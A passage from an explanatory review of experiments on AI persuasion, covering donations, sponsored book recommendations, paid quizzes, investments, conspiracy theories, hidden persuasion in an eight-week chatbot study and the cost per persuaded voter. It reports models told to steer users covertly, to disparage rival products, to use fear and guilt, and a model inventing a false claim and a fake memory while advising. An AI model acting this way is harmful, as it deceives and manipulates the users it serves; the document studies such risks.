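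The model wrote three of the six posts and people wrote the other three. Each set had one generic post, one suited to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one suited to somebody very different. For example, a young, left-leaning, non-religious woman might see a post aimed at an older, right-leaning, religious man.

In the first experiment, 16 people with graduate-level training in behavioural science wrote the human posts. On average, each of the model's posts received 14.2% of the bonus and each human post received 12.7%. In the second, 164 members of the public wrote the human posts, with $10 prizes for the ten most effective. Each of their posts received 10.5% on average, and each of the model's received 13.3%. The model's lead was statistically significant in both experiments but amounted to 0.1 to 0.3 cents per post.

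The researchers reused the model's posts from the first experiment in the second, so its larger lead there does not mean that the model had improved. They suggest that the trained writers may have been better than the public, even though the public could win prizes and wrote their personalised posts for people like themselves.

In the first experiment, suitably personalised posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, they received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. Caffier and colleagues think they did better because the new human writers understood their own groups better. That cannot fully explain the gain, because the model's personalised posts also seemed to do better than its generic ones in the second experiment, although their text had not changed. Some of the gain could be due to chance or to differences between the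 two samples of readers. Together, the experiments suggest that personal details help a little at most, which is also what *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found for opinions.

Persuasiveness ratings again did not always match donations. In the second experiment, readers rated the model's mismatched posts clearly less persuasive than its generic ones, but donated about the same amount after reading either kind. Choosing between the two by their ratings would therefore have made little difference to how much a charity raised.

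### One message or a whole conversation

A model can raise more money than people do through both short appeals and fundraising conversations, but the size of its lead differs between the two. The obvious explanation is that a model cannot answer an objection, ask for a bit more or supply thirty facts in a 280-character post. In the first experiment with posts, the human appeals were slightly longer than the model's (39 words compared with 36), so the model's small lead there must come from how it wrote rather than from the length of its appeals.

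However, the studies also measured different things. The fundraising study compared giving with a control group, so it shows how much extra money each side brought in. Caffier and colleagues did not include a group that saw no appeals. People gave away 81% of their bonus in their first experiment and 71% in the second. Some of the money the model's posts raised may have come from the other charities on the page rather than from people giving more.

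An experiment that used a model for both the conversation and the single message gives better evidence on the format. White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, had about 1,950 Americans divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which evaluators rate as one of the most effective. A conversation with a model that argued for the foundation increased donations to it by 46.6% relative to a control conversation, and a single message written by a model increased them by 28.7%. A later account of what appears to be the same experiment, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, reports 45.9% for the conversation and again 28.7% for the message.

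The message had about three-fifths of the conversation's effect. If the control group had given the foundation 40 cents, for example, the message would have added about 11 cents and the conversation about 18. The conversation also changed people's moral attitudes, so in this case both opinion and behaviour changed. But participants could not keep any of the dollar, so their choice does not measure generosity, and neither does the 25p choice in the petition experiments.

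Conversation thus seems to help a model raise money, which could explain part of the gap between the two sets of results. It is less clear whether conversation increases a model's lead over people, because human fundraisers can also answer objections and ask for more, and White and colleagues had no human persuaders. Testing this would require people and models to raise money for the same charity, using both single messages and conversations, with the same bonus at stake.

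## Purchases, paid decisions, sharing and habits

Changes in opinion and behaviour can also differ when people shop, invest or look after their health, though not always in the way they did with petitions. A chatbot can change which book people choose without making them value it more, and it can change which food supplement they prefer without making them more likely to pay for one. Belief and action are closely linked in a quiz that pays for correct answers, because the action is giving the answer. Some of these studies involved real money, while others only asked people to pick products on a screen or write a post that nobody would see.

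### Choosing a sponsored book

The 2,012 participants in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* were Americans who read e-books at least once or twice a week. Each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books displayed as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The other four groups talked with a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models of the time. In one chatbot group, sponsored books came first but had neutral descriptions. In the other three, the model had instructions to steer people toward sponsored books.

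| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Kept their book instead of taking $1 | Noticed any steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 33.1% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 30.3% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 37.6% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 38.7% | 39.9% |
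| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 38.2% | 14.6% |

The gap of 4.4 percentage points between the search page and the neutral chatbot could be due to chance, but it grew by another 34 points when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. None of the five models was clearly more persuasive than the others.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that their book suited them. The average was 3.85 after using the search page and 3.79 after talking with the persuasive chatbot. Their stated intention to read the book within a month was also about the same (4.25 and 4.29). Participants enjoyed the chatbot more than the search page. The persuasive chatbot had a very large effect on which book they chose, but no detectable effect on their confidence in the choice or their intention to read the book.

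The researchers conclude that the chatbot created genuine conviction, since people it had steered were as willing as anyone else to keep their book rather than take a dollar. Another reading is that few people cared much which book they got, which would make their choices easy to redirect. Almost two-thirds took the dollar, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. The comparison is also imprecise, so the true rate of keeping the book could be from about 5 percentage points lower to 14 points higher with the persuasive chatbot than with the search page.

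A sponsor would still gain a lot. Suppose people are as likely to keep a sponsored book as any other. Multiplying the first two columns of the table gives the share of participants who end up with a sponsored book:

- search page: 0.224 × 0.331 = 7.4%
- persuasive chatbot: 0.612 × 0.376 = 23.0%

The sponsor's sales would triple, while the total number of books kept would rise only from 33 to 38 per hundred people, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the sponsor's added sales would be taken from other publishers. The chatbot steered people who were already choosing a book toward a different one, whereas the models in the petition experiments got people to act on opinions they already held.

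Each participant gave opinion ratings only for the book she had chosen, and nobody rated the sponsored books before and after the conversation. The chatbot may have made people like those books more, but the study could not have detected it.

### Noticing the steering

Fewer than a quarter of the people who talked with the persuasive chatbot noticed any steering. On average, 80% of the books that those people named as promoted were sponsored. People who suspected steering on the search page did little better than guessing.

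With a warning and labels, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 points. That drop could be due to chance, but the data would also fit a drop of as much as 15 points. Three in five people who had read the warning and seen the labels still reported no steering. Some of them may have seen the labels but not counted ordinary advertising as bias. If so, their answers understate how much they noticed, and the same is probably true in the other groups.

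When the chatbot hid its persuasion, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was about 20 percentage points lower than when it was openly enthusiastic, but still well above the share with the search page. People who used the covert chatbot were about as unsuspecting as those who had received neutral descriptions.

The models promoted sponsored books partly by disparaging other books. In the group with no labels and no instruction to hide, they added caveats or warnings to other books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave other books flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. They also wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book. Caveats and flat descriptions of other books were the two tactics most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book, ahead of linking a book to the reader's tastes. Superlatives had no clear association with choice,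 probably because the models used them for nearly every sponsored book. These associations do not prove that the caveats worked, because a reader who already liked a sponsored book may have prompted the model to dismiss the rest.

This form of influence is hard to notice because shoppers see nothing odd in a lukewarm recommendation. It also differs from the fact-heavy persuasion that works best on political opinions. The descriptions of sponsored books used less analytical language than those of other books.

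After collecting the data, the researchers found that they could not deliver the books, so they paid participants the retail price instead. This does not affect the results, because participants expected to receive a real book when they chose.

### Quiz answers that cost money

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion on questions with right and wrong answers. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some questions tested general knowledge, such as whether the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila or Port Alba. Others asked for forecasts, such as whether a share price would rise.

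A fifth of the participants worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with an adviser, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, software randomly assigned the adviser to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. The human advisers earned money when people followed their advice. Quiz takers knew that their adviser might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

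| Adviser | Correct after true advice | Correct after false advice | Average confidence in answers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 78.9 |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 75.3 |
| None | 70.2% (no advice) | 70.2% (no advice) | 66.5 |

Compared with working alone, people got about 12 more questions per hundred right with true advice from Claude, and about 15 fewer right with false advice. The larger loss doesn't mean that people were more open to falsehood, because they had more right answers to lose. Alone, they got 30% of answers wrong, so true advice could correct at most 30 answers per hundred, and it corrected about two-fifths of those. False advice could turn up to 70 right answers into wrong ones, and it did so for about a fifth of them.

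The confidence ratings are more worrying. People advised by Claude were 12 points more confident than people working alone, but their overall accuracy was almost the same, at roughly 69%, because about half the advice was false.

In this experiment, people's actions could hardly differ from their beliefs. Someone who becomes convinced that Port Alba is the capital only has to select it, and the payment gives her no reason to select an answer she thinks is wrong. She doesn't have to fill in a form, give away an email address or remember to act later. The quiz shows that persuasion can cost people money when an act follows directly from a belief, but it is a poor guide to acts that require a further step.

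### Wording that conveys conviction

Liu and colleagues looked for reasons for Claude's lead by comparing its language with that of the human advisers. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human advisers about 14. Claude also used fewer hedges, such as "maybe" or "probably", and more words that mark the top end of a scale, such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally", which linguists call maximisers.

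People tend to treat a confident speaker as a knowledgeable one, so this wording might make advice more convincing. The researchers tested the idea with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step:

indirect effect = a × b

Claude used about 0.15 more maximisers per 100 words than the human advisers did (a), and each additional maximiser per 100 words went with a rise of 10.4 percentage points in how often people followed the advice (b). The indirect effect is therefore about 1.5 points. Claude's total lead over the human advisers, averaged over true and false advice, was 7.6 points, so maximisers would account for only about a fifth of it.

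Even that fifth is uncertain, because the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance or randomly assign the wording. An adviser may write "absolutely" more often when the quiz taker already seems to agree. The list of eight maximisers is also a rough measure of conviction, since it leaves out "definitely", which appears often in Claude's published conversations.

A follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3 also suggests that emphatic wording is not enough to persuade people. DeepSeek used maximisers even more often than Claude, but overall, people did not clearly follow its advice more often than human advice. They clearly did so only when the advice was false. This comparison is weaker because the human advisers came from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a person.

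A confident tone may also backfire once people catch the adviser in a falsehood. Claude told one participant that Darwin had sailed on HMS *Endeavour* (his ship was the *Beagle*) and said it remembered this from a history of science class. Participants followed Claude's advice about 73% of the time before they had confidently rejected a false claim from it, and about 61% afterwards. Human advisers had no such drop. Claude's lead over them was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question, mainly because people followed its false advice less often.

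### Investments and food supplements

People taking a quiz can answer according to what they believe without spending anything. Akbulut and colleagues set tasks in which people who had changed their minds then had to decide whether to spend something.

In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as £1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one, while a model argued for one of the two. Afterwards they received a small bonus, £1 in the United Kingdom, and could keep it or invest it in the plan they had just made. They believed it might double, stay the same or halve. In the health task, they rated their preference between two supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that might leave them groggy and a slower one with few side effects. They could then give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement they had chosen. In both tasks, they could also ask to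 speak to a professional adviser. This request cost them nothing at the time and was closer to a stated intention.

Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, a hidden goal and one of two sets of instructions. One set told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming an outside group. The other did not mention tactics and told it not to invent information or deceive people. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

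| Outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: willing to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: gave part of bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
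| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Opinions changed more than behaviour in all three subjects. In finance, the share of people who changed their minds was 30 percentage points higher with the manipulative model than with the cards, but the share who invested their bonus was only 10 points higher. In health, the share who changed their minds was 9 points higher, but neither requests for advice nor payments for a trial rose detectably. The data don't rule out an effect of up to about 4 points on payments.

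The task design explains part of this gap. Participants could invest in whichever plan they chose and pay for whichever supplement they preferred. If the model persuades someone to buy a trial of the fast tablet instead of the slow one, the payment rate stays the same. The same problem affects the share of readers who kept their book. These measures show whether people were willing to pay for their choice, but not whether the model changed what they paid for. Recording how many people bought the supplement the model promoted would answer that question.

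In the health task, the model without manipulative instructions was also worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics made it repetitive, and participants did rate it less knowledgeable and engaging on health than on the other subjects. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

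Participants in India were more likely than those in Britain or the United States to commit to an action in the policy and health tasks, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. These figures combine people who talked with a model and people who read cards, so they may have more to do with a general willingness to sign or pay than with any response to AI.

### More manipulation without more success

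The policy conversations are the most direct test of whether manipulative tactics work, because Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only there. A second model checked every reply and flagged at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% from the model given only the goal. Yet willingness to sign a petition differed by only 1.5 percentage points between the people who talked to each model, with a margin of error of about 4, and the shares who gave money were almost identical.

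Across all three subjects, explicitly telling the model to manipulate people never led to detectably more behaviour change than giving it the goal alone, but it sometimes changed opinions more. In health, 55% of people changed sides after talking with the manipulative model, compared with 41% after talking with the model given only the goal. In finance, the manipulative model more often strengthened a preference that people already had.

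In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while blaming an outside group and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more change in belief. A model may turn to fear when someone is already resisting, so the result may not mean that frightening people backfires. The researchers did not correct these results for the number of tests they ran.

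The counts are approximate. The judging model's labels matched those of experts on about 95% of clear examples, but matched those of ordinary human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. The model can probably detect a threefold difference between two sets of instructions, but may be unreliable for a single borderline reply.

Banning obvious manipulative tactics would therefore reduce the harm that Akbulut and colleagues attribute to the process, but it might do little to reduce a model's influence. A developer who counted only tactics could rate a model as safe even if it was nearly as effective at getting people to sign as a model that used more of them.

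### Posting about conspiracy theories

Sharing a claim can spread a changed belief to other people. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model argued either for or against the theory. The researchers measured participants' belief before and after the conversation, and also had them write a mock social media post.

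A version of the model with its safeguards removed was about as good at strengthening belief in a theory as at weakening it, and the standard version had similar effects. But only the conversations that argued against a theory had a large effect on what people wrote in their posts, a difference that could not have been predicted from the belief ratings alone.

One possible explanation is that a moderate change of belief is enough to stop someone from endorsing a theory but not enough to make her promote it. A person who goes from unsure to fairly convinced may still worry about looking gullible. Someone who comes to doubt the theory risks little by writing that it is wrong, and she has just heard several reasons she can repeat. Social pressure could therefore widen the gap between opinion and action for people who become more convinced and narrow it for people who become less convinced.

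Writing a mock post is observed behaviour, but little is at stake because no real audience will read it. A real audience would probably make people more reluctant to defend a conspiracy theory under their own name. In an online group where most members already believe the theory, an audience might make people more willing to defend it, but mock posts can't be used to test this.

The researchers also instructed the model to use only accurate information, which greatly reduced its ability to strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Plausibly, this is because few facts support a false theory, so the model had little evidence to present when it could not invent any.

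The same restriction may do much less on other subjects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, and both sides of a dispute about taxes or housing can usually find true facts to cite. Akbulut and colleagues' model did nearly as well in the policy and finance tasks when told not to deceive people. Accuracy rules therefore look more useful against false claims about the world than against one-sided arguments for a policy or a product. Whoever writes the system prompt also has to include them, and someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory has no reason to do so.

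### Environmental choices

Researchers who want people to live more sustainably often hope to change habits, which form when people repeat an act over weeks or months. So far, two experiments with conversational AI have measured something closer to intentions and preferences than to habits.

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups spoke aloud with an animated character for at least five minutes: a beluga whale that described changes to its Arctic home, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. A fifth group used a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Before and after, participants chose between more and less sustainable versions of everyday products and answered questions about their environmental attitudes.

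Talking with any of the four characters led people to choose more sustainable products than having no conversation did. Only the whale also detectably improved environmental attitudes. The other three changed choices without a detectable change in general attitudes, which resembles the pattern in the petition experiments. However, direct comparisons did not show that the whale was better than the other characters, and its effect on attitudes may have been only slightly larger than theirs.

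The text chatbot seems to have had almost no effect. The characters' advantage over it (0.398 to 0.604 in the study's regressions) was nearly the same size as their advantage over no conversation (0.401 to 0.609). The chatbot had the same facts about packaging as the characters, so information alone cannot explain their success. The voice, the face or the experience of speaking aloud must have helped, but the experiment did not test these separately.

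This result makes it less likely that participants were only trying to please the researchers, since those who typed to the chatbot could also guess the purpose and their choices hardly changed. A more serious problem is that participants didn't buy or receive anything. Choosing a refill pouch on a screen costs no money and requires no trip to a shop that sells refills, so this stated preference is weak evidence of what the same person will later buy.

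### Simulated participants as stand-ins for people

Experiments with thousands of people are expensive, so some researchers have begun to test persuasion on language models that play the part of participants. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, compared the two directly. Their subject was climate change and single-use plastic, and each of their three groups had about 1,200 members:

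- real American adults;
- simulated participants, which were language models given the traits of those same adults;
- synthetic participants, which were language models given invented profiles.

Members of each group read a fixed text, talked with a standard chatbot or talked with a personalised one. The persuasion strategy was to have them imagine their future selves, appeal to their moral values, suggest concrete actions or use whatever approach the model selected. The study measured participants' self-reported environmental stance and intentions, so even the human results do not show whether anyone used less plastic.

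The real people's answers barely changed, but both kinds of artificial participant responded strongly. A researcher who had tested only the artificial participants would have concluded that the chatbots worked. The simulated participants, whose profiles were copied from real people, came closer to the human results than the invented ones, but still exaggerated the effects.

Artificial participants may exaggerate people's responses to some strategies more than others, so the strategy that works best on them may not work best on people. If they always responded five times as strongly as people, the exaggeration would not matter much, because the best strategy would be the same for both. A language model can easily produce agreement with a well-organised moral argument, because it has no routine to change and never has to decide in a shop whether to buy a plastic bottle. And where people hardly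 respond to any of the strategies, there is little for a simulation to rank.

Simulated participants can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues ran their policy conversations with both real and simulated participants. The model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, about twice the rate with real ones. Some of the difference may come from the instructions, which the researchers could make harsher when no person would read the replies. But a safety test that relied on the simulated conversations would have overestimated how often the model manipulated people in the experiment.

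Simulation is least suited to measuring the gap between opinion and action. A simulated participant can write that it supports a petition, intends to sign it and has signed it, but in each case it only produces text. It has no email address to keep private or bonus to give up. It can imitate the gap only if its developers already know the gap's size and build it in, and that size is what the experiment would be meant to measure.

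## How long effects last and how far they reach

Researchers have measured most effects of AI persuasion within minutes of a conversation, among people they paid to take part. A campaign usually needs a change in opinion to last until polling day, but follow-up surveys suggest that most of the change disappears within months. A campaign also has to find people who are willing to talk, which may be the bigger obstacle.

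### Opinions weeks and months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited back everyone who had taken part in their contest between AI and human persuaders. People from the three opinion studies rated the same policy positions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

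About 14% of the AI's effect remained at the follow-up, compared with about 5% of the humans' effect, but both figures are rough. The AI's remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original, and the humans' could also be up to about a quarter of the original. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, although people in the AI and human groups returned at similar rates.

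If long, fast messages left participants little time to argue back, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that the AI's effect should have faded faster than that of the slower human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found no sign that it did.

Other studies followed up sooner and found that more of the effect remained. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* followed up after a month with people who had talked with GPT-4o. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, followed up after five weeks with Americans who had discussed immigration with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A side test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* compared a chatbot that gave a positive view of social media with one that gave a balanced view, then asked participants again three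 weeks later.

| Study | Time until follow-up | Effect at first, then later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side test on social media | 3 weeks | 0.168, then 0.101 standard deviations | 60% |
| Levers study | 1 month | Reported as a share | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 0.363, then 0.206 points on a five-point scale | 57% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 5 to 10 months | 12.9, then 1.9 points out of 100 | 14% |

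The differences among the first three rows may not mean much, because the share that remains depends partly on how researchers measure it. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of the chatbot's effect remained on a scale that averages three questions. But when they counted only whether people supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so 38% remained. The effect of a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy faded just as much as the chatbot's.

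The last row suggests that the effect fades more slowly over time. If it had kept fading at the rate of the first month in the Levers study, only about 1% would have remained after five months. Perhaps some people change their minds for good while others soon return to their old view. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and participants.

An earlier experiment suggested that the effects could last much longer. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that people who had discussed a conspiracy theory with a model still believed in it less two months later, and the effect showed no sign of fading. A belief that a particular event was staged may be easier to change permanently than an attitude toward a policy. Someone who learns why the evidence for a theory is weak may never hear a new argument for it, whereas arguments about taxes and immigration are in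 the news every week. This would fit Festinger's suggestion that a new opinion fades when people return to the surroundings that produced the old one.

### Acts that count at once

The effects on donations were no longer detectable about four and a half months later, when participants in the fundraising study received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7p on the day to 1.4p, with a plausible range from 2.2p in the canvassers' favour to 5.0p in the AI's.

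The charity still had the money from the first day, so fading matters less for an act someone completes right after the conversation than for an opinion they are meant to act on later. If the woman signs the child poverty petition today, her signature counts even if she has forgotten the conversation by spring. But if a model persuades her neighbour to oppose the two-child limit ten months before an election, little of that change is likely to be left when he votes.

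Some actions also depend on the persuasive effect lasting. A monthly donor can cancel, and a person who promises to vote has to remember and still care on election day.

A campaign could reduce the problem by holding its conversations shortly before the vote. Human canvassers can reach only so many people in the last week, but a model can talk to any number of people at once, if enough agree to talk.

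### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The largest test of AI persuasion in ordinary use took place in the summer of 2026. Researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to invite them to use a new chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT or Claude. Only 4,423 enrolled, about one in 1,100. They spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, with no attempts to persuade them apart from the side test on social media.

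The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight weeks, and paid everyone who held at least ten conversations a week. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The instructions limited it to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

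The hidden persuasion moved attitudes about a tenth as far as the open conversation did (0.034 versus 0.36 standard deviations). On the yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation's effect was 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion's effect was 1 point, with a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7, which includes zero.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had occasion to mention basic income, which it did in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics about money to everyone's home screen. Even so, 40% never came across the subject. The researchers had chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. Other issues would have given the chatbot fewer chances, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations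 and abortion in 0.04%.

Rarity does not explain most of the gap, though. The instructions raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive mention by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from these people, the effect on each of them was:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This effect is twice the group average but only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. A passing mention is a much weaker form of persuasion. The sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words in a typical conversation, while the chatbot wrote 212 words in the open one. More mentions did not seem to increase the effect. The third of users with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their attitudes did not change more.

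The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas many people in the hidden group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. If the open effect shrank to between 40% and 60% of its original size within a month, as the earlier follow-ups suggest, it would be about four to six times the hidden effect instead of ten. The researchers had planned to check this with another survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small.

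People in the hidden group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, and said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they sent about as many messages as the control group, at least during the experiment, so a company that tracked only usage would have missed their dissatisfaction.

The experiment measured opinions, so it does not show how hidden persuasion would affect actions. It could hardly have tested mobilisation, since the chatbot always argued against users' views if they had one. Nobody has reported a comparable field experiment on a chatbot that agreed with its users and occasionally mentioned a petition.

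### Multiplying reach by effect

The influence of a persuasive chatbot depends on four things:

lasting changes = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share that lasts

Chen and colleagues provide numbers for all four. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages, or about 0.9%. The chatbot's effect on support for lower college fees was 13 percentage points, of which 38% lasted five weeks. If a million people saw the advertisement, the result would be roughly:

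1,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.13 × 0.38 ≈ 435 people

An effect of 13 percentage points sounds large, but it changes the opinion of fewer than one in 2,000 people who see the advertisement.

The same approach shows when open persuasion would change more people's answers than hidden persuasion. Suppose a company has a million users. Based on the eight-week experiment, hidden persuasion would change the answers of about 10,000 of them (1% of all users, including those who never see a mention). An open conversation changes the answers of 21 in every 100 people who have one, so about 48,000 users (4.8%) would need to agree to talk to match that number.

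That threshold is uncertain. It rises to about 9% if the effects are measured in standard deviations instead of with the yes-or-no question, and it would be 18% if the hidden effect were at the top of its range. The threshold also assumes that both effects last equally well, but a hidden chatbot can keep repeating its message, while the effect of a single conversation fades. If only 40% of the open effect lasted and the hidden effect held steady, 12% of users would have to agree.

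Meta's users fell well short of all these thresholds, even when offered a dollar. People who already use a chatbot every day might be more willing to discuss a policy with it than people scrolling through social media, but the 0.9% figure is a reason not to assume so.

### Chatbots compared with campaign advertisements

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. This comparison matters to campaigns because they already have other ways to reach people, including advertisements.

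Newer models did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments that tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. In the first, conversations raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. The second comparison is less reliable because the advertisement appeared as a blank page due to a fault, so the researchers took its effect from their earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the participants.

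Better models may not be the only reason for the improvement. The 2025 prompts drew on training materials for door-to-door canvassers and instructed the chatbot to listen, show compassion and build rapport. The 2026 prompts instructed it either simply to persuade or to use information. Deep canvassing was the least persuasive strategy in the Levers study, so the 2025 instructions may have held the earlier chatbots back. The 2026 chatbots also wrote more, about 614 words in a typical conversation compared with 281.

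The effect of instructions also complicates the case for facts. The information prompt from the Levers study had no advantage over the plain one when averaged across models. In the second experiment it seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 points with the information prompt and 20.4 without it. Chen, Kalla and Le think the prompt's value depends on the model. A campaign that relied on the Levers finding could therefore have chosen a much less persuasive chatbot.

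In these comparisons, both sides had an audience that was paid to pay attention. The comparisons also cover only immediate opinions. The 2024 US election study provides some evidence of a longer effect, since many participants still felt persuaded a month later, according to Scientific American.

### Why exposure may matter more

In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025), Ben Tappin, who worked on both the Levers study and the petition experiments, argues that research has wrongly concentrated on persuasiveness rather than exposure. The total impact of digital content depends on both how many people see it and how persuasive it is per person. Exposure varies far more between pieces of content than persuasiveness does, so it usually has more influence on total impact.

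In Chen, Kalla and Le's second experiment, the weakest combination of model and prompt changed opinions by 10.4 points and the strongest by 20.4, about twice as much. The number of people who have a conversation can vary far more, from a few dozen to many millions. A campaign's total effect is the average change per person multiplied by the number of people, so finding ten times as many willing people for the weakest chatbot gains about five times as much as using the strongest chatbot on the original audience.

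A chatbot's persuasiveness can affect how many people it reaches. In the eight-week experiment, researchers took real messages from users, generated openly persuasive replies to them, and had a separate model estimate which replies people would prefer. The hidden chatbot's original replies scored higher than the openly persuasive ones in 67% of cases. If a company makes its assistant argue harder, fewer people may therefore want to use it. Greater persuasion per conversation can still matter a lot when the audience is fixed, as with members of a jury or the residents of a small town.

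### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimated how much it would cost to reach people. Based on their first experiment, they assumed that for every 20 people who talked to a chatbot or watched a video, there would be about one extra supporter a month later. They then tried three ways of getting people to talk to the chatbot.

| Method | Cost per person contacted | Assumed real-world effect, as a share of the survey effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
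|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid volunteers from Meta | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants from Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper on these figures. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports nearly the same range, $48 to $75, from the version published in a political science journal in 2026.

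The result depends almost entirely on the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. They acknowledge that both choices favour the chatbot, and that participants recruited through Prolific engaged with it more than those recruited through Meta.

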